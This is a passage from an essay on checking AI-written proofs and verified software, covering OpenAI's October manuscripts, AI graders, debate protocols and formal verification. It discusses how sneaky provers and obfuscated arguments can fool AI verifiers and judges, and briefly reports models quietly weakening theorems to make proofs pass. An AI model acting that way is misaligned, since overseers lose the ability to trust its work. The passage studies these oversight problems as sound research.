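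Such further work is evidence too, because it is hard to build on an argument without understanding it. Sienicki and Sienicki point to another of OpenAI's results, a construction of a non-sofic group, which is roughly a group that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate. Two later papers used the same mechanism to construct more examples. A serious flaw in the mechanism would probably have caused problems in both papers, although neither checked OpenAI's proof sentence by sentence.

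A famous problem attracts enough specialists for this kind of scrutiny. It is much harder to arrange for hundreds of results at once.

### The October release

The 722 manuscripts of 6 October came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI prompted the model to give a full solution even if the problem was open. Each of the 372 families can include alternative proofs and consequences of a main result, so there are far fewer separate discoveries than manuscripts.

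Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results in the repository had a formalisation after the first corrections. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over the sign error and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might have problems. It keeps earlier versions public, so readers can see what it changed, and it plans to add more formal proofs.

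The three early withdrawals give only a lower bound on the error rate, which could be higher than 3 in 722, or about 0.4%. About 422 of the original manuscripts had no formal proof of their main result. If readers had carefully checked all of these by 7 October and missed nothing, three failures would mean an error rate of 0.7% among them. If readers had checked only 30, the same three failures would suggest a rate of 10%, or about 42 bad manuscripts in all. Nobody knows how many they had checked, though one day is very little time to referee research mathematics. The three manuscripts also failed because of a single sign error, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

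The fourteen revisions are also hard to interpret. Clarifying a condition may only help the reader, or it may correct a theorem that was false as originally stated.

Thezvi argues that the model's own checking must have been fairly good because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and, had it been poor, would have found many more by now. This argument is reasonable for the famous problems but much weaker for a manuscript in a narrow field whose few specialists have not opened it.

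The large number of problems is another reason for caution. Suppose the model finds correct proofs for 350 of the 4,000 problems and produces convincing but wrong proofs for 1% of the other 3,650. Then about 37 of the 387 apparent successes, or nearly 10%, are wrong. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's actual error rate may be much lower. But a model that rarely produces a convincing wrong proof can still produce many of them if it tries enough problems it cannot solve. Results that also have a formal proof avoid this risk.

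### An answer the experts overturned

First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, gave experts a better way to judge AI-written proofs. It had ten research problems whose authors knew the solutions but had told few other people. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on 14 February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, it explained that it had first thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. It still gave five other attempts a high chance of being correct.

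OpenAI had already used several checks on its attempts, but does not say which it applied to problem 2. Experts gave feedback on some proofs, and the model exchanged messages with ChatGPT, partly for verification. For some problems, people chose the best of several attempts. Choosing the most convincing attempt favours correct proofs, but also wrong proofs whose errors are hard to see.

Ten problems are too few to estimate an error rate, but the case shows that a laboratory can misjudge a prose proof even after careful consideration. It took people who already knew the answer, along with other readers, to correct the mistake. Nobody has a known answer to compare with the proofs for the open problems in the October release.

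Reviewers can at least be precise about what they have done. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between confirmed errors, necessary steps that lack justification, and omissions that the reader can easily fill in. They also recommend reporting when a check was too shallow to support any verdict. This is probably true of the checks so far on most of the October manuscripts without Lean proofs.

### AI systems as graders

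AI systems can referee hundreds of manuscripts quickly, but they can be too generous when they grade proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require full proofs. Human graders gave the solutions very low marks. Models that graded the same solutions inflated the scores by up to a factor of 20, because they gave credit for wrong or unjustified reasoning.

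Better models narrowed this gap within months. Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model they tested, judged about 85% of proofs correctly, compared with about 90% for a human grader. Today's models are probably better still. However, these were mostly competition problems, which have short proofs and well-known solutions, so the results may not carry over to errors like a mistaken citation of a specialist theorem on page 80 of a research manuscript.

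A grader with 85% accuracy is useful for deciding what to read first. Suppose 40 of 400 manuscripts are wrong, and the grader is right 85% of the time on both good and bad ones. It rejects 34 of the bad manuscripts and 54 of the good ones. Experts can start with those 88, of which more than a third are wrong. Of the 312 it accepts, six are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10% to about 2%. This is a large improvement, but it gives far less assurance than a kernel does.

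The calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the author's. They may well be related if both are versions of the same model, or if two companies trained their models on similar texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. On one collection of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges prefer answers from models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. An AI system that uses a false lemma when writing a proof may also accept that lemma when grading one.

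Planting errors is one way to measure such blind spots. If someone inserts 50 errors into sound proofs and a grader finds 40, the grader detects about 80% of errors of that kind. If it also finds 12 genuine errors, the best estimate is that there are 15. This method could turn a count of withdrawals into an error rate. But errors inserted by hand may be easier to notice than errors that got past a strong model's own checks, so the true number of genuine errors could be higher.

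### Debate over a long argument

A second AI system can argue against a proof as well as grade it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge weaker than either. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

When two systems disagree about a long calculation, a judge can settle the dispute by checking one step instead of the whole calculation. Suppose one system reports the result of a million-step calculation and another disputes it. The first states the intermediate result after 500,000 steps. If the second agrees with that value, the disagreement must be about the later half. If not, it is about the earlier half. They divide the disputed half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A system that has the correct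 calculation can always win, whether it is reporting the result or disputing it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a much more general result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle the same very large class of problems as interactive proofs can. But the result depends heavily on the assumption of perfect play, because a perfect debater can find any flaw.

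Real debaters may not be able to find the error in a false argument. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can offer a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater may be sure that the argument contains an error but unable to find it. Saying so doesn't help the judge, since anyone could say the same about a correct argument. Someone facing a 1,000-page prose proof of a theorem they do not believe is in a very similar position.

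Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a different protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but does not have to find the error. The prover then chooses one of them and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the process continues with that claim.

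Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas, and the estimator suspects that one is false but cannot tell which. It can give each lemma a 99% probability of being true. If the lemmas are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37%, so the judge should not accept the theorem. To improve on these estimates, the prover would have to show that a particular lemma deserves a different probability, which it cannot reliably do if it does not know where the flaw is either. If all the lemmas are true and the prover can defend them, the estimator loses because its probabilities are too low.

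The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the verdict on the main one. Many mathematical proofs are not stable in this sense. If 1,000 lemmas are all true but the debater cannot raise the estimator's probability for any of them above 99.9%, the product is again only about 37%. To convince the judge, an honest debater would need a shorter argument or several independent ones. The protocol is therefore an advance in theory, but it seems better suited to claims with several lines of support than to proofs that fail if any one lemma is false.

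Experiments with debate have mostly used much easier material than research proofs. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. But the debaters could quote the story, and a false claim about a plot is easy to refute with a quotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues included tasks such as mathematics, where the judge sees the same question as the debaters. On those tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. There is still no evidence that debate can find errors in research proofs.

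### Training systems to write checkable proofs

Debate is a way to find weak points in an existing argument. Another approach is to train the author to write arguments that are easy to check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a game between a prover, which tries to make the verifier accept an answer, and a verifier, which is rewarded for judging correctly. The paper shows that the verifier ends up able to rely on the answers it accepts in only some versions of the game, and that the order in which the players choose their strategies matters.

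In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried a version on school arithmetic problems. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a stronger model in two roles. They rewarded it as a helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

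The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. This is useful because training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder to follow. But the same people became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The method therefore helps a reader who knows that the prover's training rewarded honesty. It also produces a prover that is better at writing convincing wrong solutions, and a reader with only the text may not know which prover wrote it.

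Shao and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to harder problems in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a verifier to score proofs and list their faults, then used it to reward a model that wrote proofs. A verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing faults, so they trained another model, a checker, to check the reported faults. With the checker's help, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the checker also measured that quality, so the figure is not independent evidence that the faults were real.

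This kind of training is likely to improve proofs that nobody formalises. It also makes the trained verifier unreliable for the final check, because the model writing the proofs has been trained to produce what that verifier accepts. A reviewer should use a grader that played no part in the training.

### Rules for releasing proofs nobody understands

Even with better graders, the question of what a laboratory owes its readers remains open. After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They decided instead, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), according to the group's own account. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They are unpaid, and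 Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that they signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. Their role is only advisory. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that OpenAI explicitly excluded the pace of its internal progress from the group's remit.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, after more than 600 people replied to a survey. It first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Because laboratories still run these tests, the rest explains how to release the results.

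A mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should follow the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal, and giving talks. For results that nobody understands yet, AGMAI asks the laboratory to do more of the work before release. The laboratory should search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas, even if its model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper.

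Both requests respond to complaints. Scientific American reports that the key step of one OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was "not written for humans". A reader who has to decode unfamiliar terms has less attention left for finding errors.

AGMAI also lists information that would help people judge a release. OpenAI consulted the group before the October release and met some of its requests but not others. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes what was missing.

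| AGMAI's request | The October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | OpenAI did not name it |
| Publish the prompts | Not published, though thezvi quotes a line from one |
| Summarise the model's reasoning | Done for 10 of the 372 families |
| Give the computing time and cost | Estimates of computing used |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted |
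| Formalise proofs as far as possible | About 42% of main results |
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |

Without the number of failures, nobody could do even a rough version of the calculation about 4,000 problems. It would be even more useful if OpenAI disclosed how many wrong proofs its checks had caught before release. The choice of repository matters because a laboratory should not be in charge of the record of its own mistakes. OpenAI does keep old versions public, and it has said it is considering community-hosted alternatives.

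AGMAI did not endorse the results, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out. AGMAI wants laboratories to help fund the work of understanding them and existing nonprofit institutions to allocate the money. That work also needs professional recognition. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians who met on 22 and 23 October, recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of mathematical work shifts. It also recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, not replace it.

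### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

AGMAI's first principle is that laboratories should release significant results as soon as possible. An early test came on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four known forces, but nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent mathematical object. Showing this is one part of a Millennium Prize problem. The other part, which OpenAI did not claim to have solved, is to prove the mass gap, meaning that the theory has no massless particles.

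OpenAI's model produced the prose proof on 9 September. The company held it back until a Lean version was finished on 16 October, then gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. The committee did not publish them. According to Hindustan Times, it said it first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. Woit (2026) reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that AGMAI called for immediate release.

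On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that committee members had checked whether the formal statement matched the problem. They still withheld the prose proof and did not claim to fully understand it. So the Lean version had convinced them, and the wait for the prose proof had added little to the check.

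The committee later released the pages and defended its decision. It argued that it had neither expected nor asked for the claim and felt responsible for checking it before distributing it, as moderators check submissions to a preprint server. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the secrecy had left no way to challenge misleading claims for a month. A reader commenting on his post added that moderators do not post a sensational title and abstract while withholding the paper. This criticism seems right. There is a good case for checking a long proof in private before announcing it, since an early release can waste many people's time. The case is much weaker after the announcement, because the public has heard the claim but most of the people who could find a mistake cannot read the proof. Readers found the sign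 error in the October release within a day.

The delay also protected very little. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit notes that other groups used AI agents to derive their own explanations within hours of the Lean code's release.

Woit's main objection is that the theorem establishes too little to meet the terms of the prize problem. A common way to construct such a theory is to approximate it on finer and finer grids and show that the approximations have a limit. A compactness argument can show that some selection of them has a limit without identifying it. For example, the terms of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stay between 0 and 1, so some selection must approach a limit, but one selection gives 0 and another gives 1. The official description of the prize problem excludes existence proofs of this kind unless they also establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap, and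 Woit argues that OpenAI's proof does not. The committee judged that the first part of the problem was solved, and Witten, who helped write the official description, called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the prize problem asks, not whether the theorem is true.

The released pages also cover two other theories, although OpenAI's announcement mentioned a finished formalisation only for pure Yang–Mills theory. Woit describes the committee's assessments of these two theories as highly incomplete. OpenAI had advertised one of the theories as a unified completion of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles. Woit had suspected since the announcement that this was misleading. After the release, he could point out that the construction in the text has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give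 particles their masses.

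## From a proved algorithm to a working program

Somebody has to turn a proved algorithm into a program before it can be used. The proof usually assumes ideal numbers and unlimited memory, but the program uses numbers of a fixed size. A compiler then translates the program into machine code, and a processor runs it. An error at any of these stages can produce wrong answers even if the proof is correct.

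Binary search, a well-known example, looks for a value in an ordered list by comparing it with the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain it. If lo and hi mark the ends of the remaining part, the middle is at (lo + hi)/2, rounded down, and it is easy to prove that the method finds every value in the list. Java's standard library used this formula for about nine years before Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that it could fail. Java's ordinary whole numbers cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1.5 billion and hi is 2 billion, the program computes their sum as −794,967,296, and half of that is not a position in any list. The formula lo + (hi − lo)/2 avoids the problem.

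### Refinement

Refinement is the usual way to prove that a program follows its algorithm. A program refines an algorithm if the algorithm allows everything the program can do. For example, if two unsettled junctions are equally near, Dijkstra's algorithm can settle either. A fast program keeps the unsettled junctions in a heap, a partly ordered structure with the smallest entry always at the top.

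To prove refinement, we choose a condition that links the two versions. Here, the condition is that the heap contains exactly the unsettled junctions, each with its current distance. We then show that the condition is true at the start, and that every step of the program keeps it true and matches a step the algorithm allows. The old proof about shortest routes then applies to the new program. A further refinement replaces ideal distances with 64-bit numbers, and for that we must also show that no total can become too large to fit.

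Such proofs have taken a lot of work. Donaldson (2026) gives figures for seL4, the verified core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of C, and its refinement proofs are about 165,000 lines long, or about 19 lines for every line of C. When the team later added one feature, verifying the system again took around a person-year.

Testing is an easier way to connect a proved model to a program. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what. Engineers proved properties of a short model in Lean, but the production code is a separate Rust program about ten times as long. About 100 million random tests compare the two every night, according to slides by de Moura. Amazon releases a version only if the model, proofs and tests are all current. The tests could still miss an input on which the model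 and the program differ.

### Verified compilers and translation validation

A faulty compiler can turn a source program that has been proved correct into machine code that behaves wrongly. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler, has been proved to produce machine code that does only what the C program allows, provided the C program does nothing the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Donaldson puts the project at 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 the proof. Researchers who tested CompCert with random programs found bugs in a front end that the proof did not cover but none in the verified optimisation stages, as kirancodes recalls in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

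AI is making these proofs faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) describes using Claude to prove that one stage of another compiler, CertiRocq, is correct. The proof has 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours, whereas a comparable one had taken several months by hand. Claude had that earlier proof as a model, and the human stepped in when Claude got stuck.

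Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct. A separate program compares the source code with the machine code the compiler produced from it, much as a certificate checker examines one answer at a time.

Suppose the source computes 2x/2 for an unsigned 32-bit number x, and the compiler simplifies this to x. The validator uses a solver to check whether any x gives different results. When x is 2,147,483,648, doubling it overflows to 0, so the source returns 0 but the compiled code returns 2,147,483,648, and the validator rejects the translation. If the compiler instead replaces 8x with x shifted three binary places to the left, no such x exists, and the solver can log a proof of this. Loops are harder because the validator has to find a condition that links the two versions after every round, as in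 a refinement proof.

Translation validation lets people keep an ordinary optimising compiler, whose developers can change it without repairing a proof. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues used it to extend seL4's guarantee to machine code produced by the standard compiler GCC. However, a validator may be unable to confirm a correct translation. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that fast assembly routines match Lean functions. It worked for tiny functions, but an example that counts the ones in a binary number needed more memory than the author's computer had. Several AI models could not get the method to scale either.

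Proofs about machine code also rely on a model of the processor, which may change. The instruction set of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, changes several times a week, according to de Moura, and the team building a verified compiler for it uses AI to keep up. Chip designers use a form of translation validation, in which commercial tools check that a circuit matches a higher-level description. Donaldson's group tested several of these tools with random designs and found soundness bugs, since fixed, that could make a tool report a match when there was none.

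### Proofs of running time

Proofs of correct output are not about speed. In Lean, two functions that return the same output for every input are equal, even if one takes a thousand times longer. De Moura's slides include this rule for reversing a list that starts with x and continues with xs:

reverse (x :: xs) = reverse xs ++ [x]

One way to reverse a list that starts with x is to reverse the rest and put x at the end. Each time, the program copies all the items that now come before x, so a list of n items takes 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 copies, or about 5 billion for 100,000 items. Moving items one by one from the front of one list to the front of another gives the same result in 100,000 moves. The two functions are equal, so any theorem about one is also true of the other, and no theorem about the function itself can show that the program is fast.

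A proof of running time therefore needs a cost model, which is a rule for which operations to count and how many steps each one takes. The usual approach is to write a version of the program that returns a step count along with its output, then prove a limit on the count. But the model can be wrong. Changing one array entry in Lean normally takes one step, but if another part of the program still refers to the old array, Lean copies the whole array first. ImperialViolet warns that a seemingly minor edit to the program can cause this. A million changes to an array of a million entries could then take a trillion steps instead of a million. A proof that counted one step for each change would still be valid, but its limit could be far below the number of steps the program really takes.

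This extra work is one reason proofs of running time are rarer than proofs of correct output. They are also less in demand, because users notice when a program is slow but may not notice a wrong answer.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Another simple way to estimate a program's speed is to count its instructions. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, compared instruction counts with measured running times for sorting programs found by AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that searches for short sequences of machine instructions. The correlation was at least 0.98 for routines without branches (points where a program chooses between two paths), but −0.68 for branching routines that sort up to five numbers, where longer programs tended to be faster. On another task, AlphaDev's 29-instruction program ran faster than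 a human-written one with 13, so people who care about speed still have to measure it.

AlphaDev's sorting routines for three, four and five numbers are now part of the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools. Testing can prove routines this short correct. A routine that only compares and moves numbers treats 5, 9, 7 the same as 1, 3, 2, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers have 13 possible orders: six with all different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all three equal. If a three-number routine correctly sorts one example of each, it is correct for every input.

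The number of tests grows quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 47,293 for seven. Mankowitz and colleagues reduced these to 64 and 128 by adapting the zero-one principle, a theorem that makes it enough to test sequences of zeros and ones. In the simplest case, a program only takes minimums and maximums. Suppose it wrongly puts a 7 before a 5. If we replace every input of 7 or more with 1 and every smaller input with 0, the program makes the corresponding moves and puts a 1 before a 0. So any such program that fails on some input also fails on a sequence of zeros and ones.

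Such a shortcut depends on the theorem behind it. The sorting library djbsort uses one to test programs that merge two ordered lists. A list of three and a list of five can interleave in 56 ways, but four tests are enough if the program only takes minimums and maximums. According to djbsort's documentation (2026), the test set in a 1987 paper on this method was one test short, so passing it did not prove a program correct. A correct set appeared in 2007.

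AlphaDev's gains are large for very short lists and small for long ones. On an Intel Skylake processor, the new routines sort three 32-bit integers in 55% less time and five in 71% less. Sorting 262,144 integers takes about 1% less time on that processor and 1.7% less on an ARM processor, with no measurable change on an AMD processor. Sorting 262,144 floating-point numbers takes about 1% longer than before on the Intel processor.

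The later correction concerned the AlphaDev paper's claim that no program shorter than its 17 instructions could sort three numbers, not the correctness of AlphaDev's routines. Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* gives two counterexamples. Mimicry AI's *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* also reports a 14-instruction routine for unsigned numbers that takes 17–29% less time, by the company's own measurements.

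### AlphaEvolve's matrix products and scheduling rule

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and an automatic score to choose which versions to keep. One result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method applied Volker Strassen's 1969 method for 2-by-2 matrices twice and needed 49.

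We can check such a scheme for all matrices at once by expanding the algebra. In Strassen's method, for example, the top right entry of the answer is the sum of two products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The terms with a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, leaving the correct entry whatever the numbers are. AlphaEvolve's scheme has 16 entries to check, each with 256 coefficients, one for each product of an entry of one matrix and an entry of the other. Of these 4,096 coefficients, 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. A computer can confirm this in exact arithmetic.

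The scheme's practical value is less clear. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, it lowers the exponent in the number of multiplications from about 2.807 to about 2.792, but the extra additions can outweigh the saving. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, but it assumes that ab = ba, so it cannot be applied to blocks. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues soon found a version of the 48-multiplication scheme that does not need complex numbers.

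AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, so a good rule assigns jobs in a mix that uses up both together. Google first tested the rule in a simulator on past workloads, then measured it in live use. Google reported that the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. Nobody has proved that the rule is the best possible, or that the gain will last if workloads change. Google can use it without these guarantees because a poor assignment wastes capacity but doesn't make any job's answer wrong, and engineers can monitor the effect and switch back.

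### lean-zip

For a large program that AI systems wrote and proved correct, the best-documented example is probably lean-zip. Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, in Lean. AI Engineer (2026) reports that this took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and proved its main properties. An optimised version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress when de Moura described the project in February. The main theorem is about this equation:

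```
ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress data level) = .ok data
```

It means decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte). The size limit comes from the proof. Claude gave the program a counter that limits its steps, and proved the counter is large enough for data below that size. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit. Larger files may well work too, but the theorem does not cover them.

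The theorem would also be true if both functions returned their input unchanged. The evidence that lean-zip reads and writes the real zlib format comes from other theorems and from the tests. The format also needs a formal description, and nobody can prove that this description matches the published standard. Senjak (2018) had earlier formalised the same compression method in the proof assistant Coq, and tested that formal description on a standard collection of files.

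Kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, after removing the proofs and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. In about 105 million runs on distorted inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data made that part run out of memory and crash.

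The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If a file specifies a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program writes far more. This is essentially the same mistake as in Java's binary search. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, though a fix was already under review.

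People who install lean-zip also need to check that they are calling the verified functions. The instructions in kim-em's *lean-zip* (March 2026) describe a package that connects Lean to the C libraries. Their examples call Zlib.compress, which is apparently one of those connections, but the theorem is about ZlibEncode.compress.

### Benchmarks for verified code

A single successful project doesn't show how often AI systems succeed. The newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025) summarises several benchmarks. The largest, Vericoding, has 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. General-purpose models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. On a Dafny task that requires only the proof, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In another benchmark, VerifyThisBench,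 the model must also write the specification from an English description, and o3-mini passed less than 4% of the tasks.

The languages were tested on different sets of tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Dafny also has an advantage because a solver finds much of each proof, whereas a model using Lean usually has to write more of it. But relying on a solver can cause trouble later. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon of verified Dafny code that stopped passing verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits.

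The following results are all from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Zoep cites a Microsoft team that used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in a few weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof. Theorem Labs reports in *lf-lean* that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof assistant to another with about two days of human work. ImperialViolet had models prove that the decoding tables in a small decompressor always have the right structure, which took about 20 minutes on a 20-dollar subscription. The decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one. People chose to report these successes, so they show that models can do such work but not how often they succeed.

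Success rates also mean little if the model can change the task. Zoep found that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

### What a sorting specification can leave out

A specification can be too weak even if nobody has altered it. Suppose we ask only that a sorting program's output be in order:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) : (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
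```

This program returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

The specification also has to require that each value occur the same number of times in the output as in the input, which Lean expresses as `(sort xs).Perm xs`. If it only required both lists to contain the same values, a program that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 would pass. For plain numbers, this condition and sorted order determine the output completely. But if a shop sorts orders by date and expects orders from the same day to stay in their previous sequence, the specification has to require that too.

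One way to avoid such omissions, which de Moura recommends, is to write a slow program that is obviously right and prove that the fast one always gives the same output. Comparing the output with that of a simple program that inserts each number into its proper place would rule out both faulty versions.

Neither kind of specification restricts running time or memory. A program could try every possible order until it found the right one, which for 20 different numbers could mean about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts, or 77 years at a billion a second. The specification may not restrict side effects either. A C program could return a sorted list and also send a copy to a stranger over the internet. An ordinary Lean function from lists to lists cannot do this, because its type does not allow it.

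A program's running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose a program compares a guessed password of eight lowercase letters with the right one and stops at the first wrong letter. It always gives the right answer, but an attacker who can measure its running time can work out the letters one at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. De Moura gives a similar example in which AI-written encryption code passes every test but takes a different path depending on the secret key. The specification should therefore require that secrets never affect which path the program takes or which memory it reads. The machine code needs checking too, because a compiler can add a branch that was not in the source.

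### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs from programs to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

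The main objection is that nobody can write a complete model or specification for the physical world. For example, an AI system that controls an insulin pump might come with a proof that the patient's blood sugar never falls below a safe level. The proof depends on a model of how the body absorbs food and insulin. If the model leaves out infections or a bent tube, the proof does not cover them, and adding both would still leave out other possibilities. For sorting numbers, we can prove that two conditions determine every output. We cannot prove in the same way that a model of a patient is complete, because that depends on facts about the patient's body.

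Such proofs still have value despite this objection. The model can allow for a wide range of absorption rates, so that the proof covers every patient within that range. The pump can also compare its measurements with the model's predictions and switch to a simple, cautious dose if they disagree. These precautions reduce the risk but do not justify the word "guaranteed". *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* dropped its old name, "Progress in GSAI", partly because "guarantee" does not suggest several imperfect layers of protection.

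Current work has more limited aims. In May 2026 the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency, invited proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The programme funds Keystone, a project in which Donaldson and colleagues plan to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a mathematical formula defines how to compute the next piece of text from the model's stored numbers and the preceding text. The team can try to prove that a fast implementation follows this formula, but the proof would not show that the text is true or safe to act on.

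## What an unread theorem changes in practice

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs about how fast computers can multiply matrices, multiply whole numbers and solve logical formulas. None of the proofs has made a program faster yet, though these tasks take up a large share of the world's computing. So far, the proofs mainly affect what researchers can assume when they reason about other problems.

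### Matrix multiplication and the exponent 9/4

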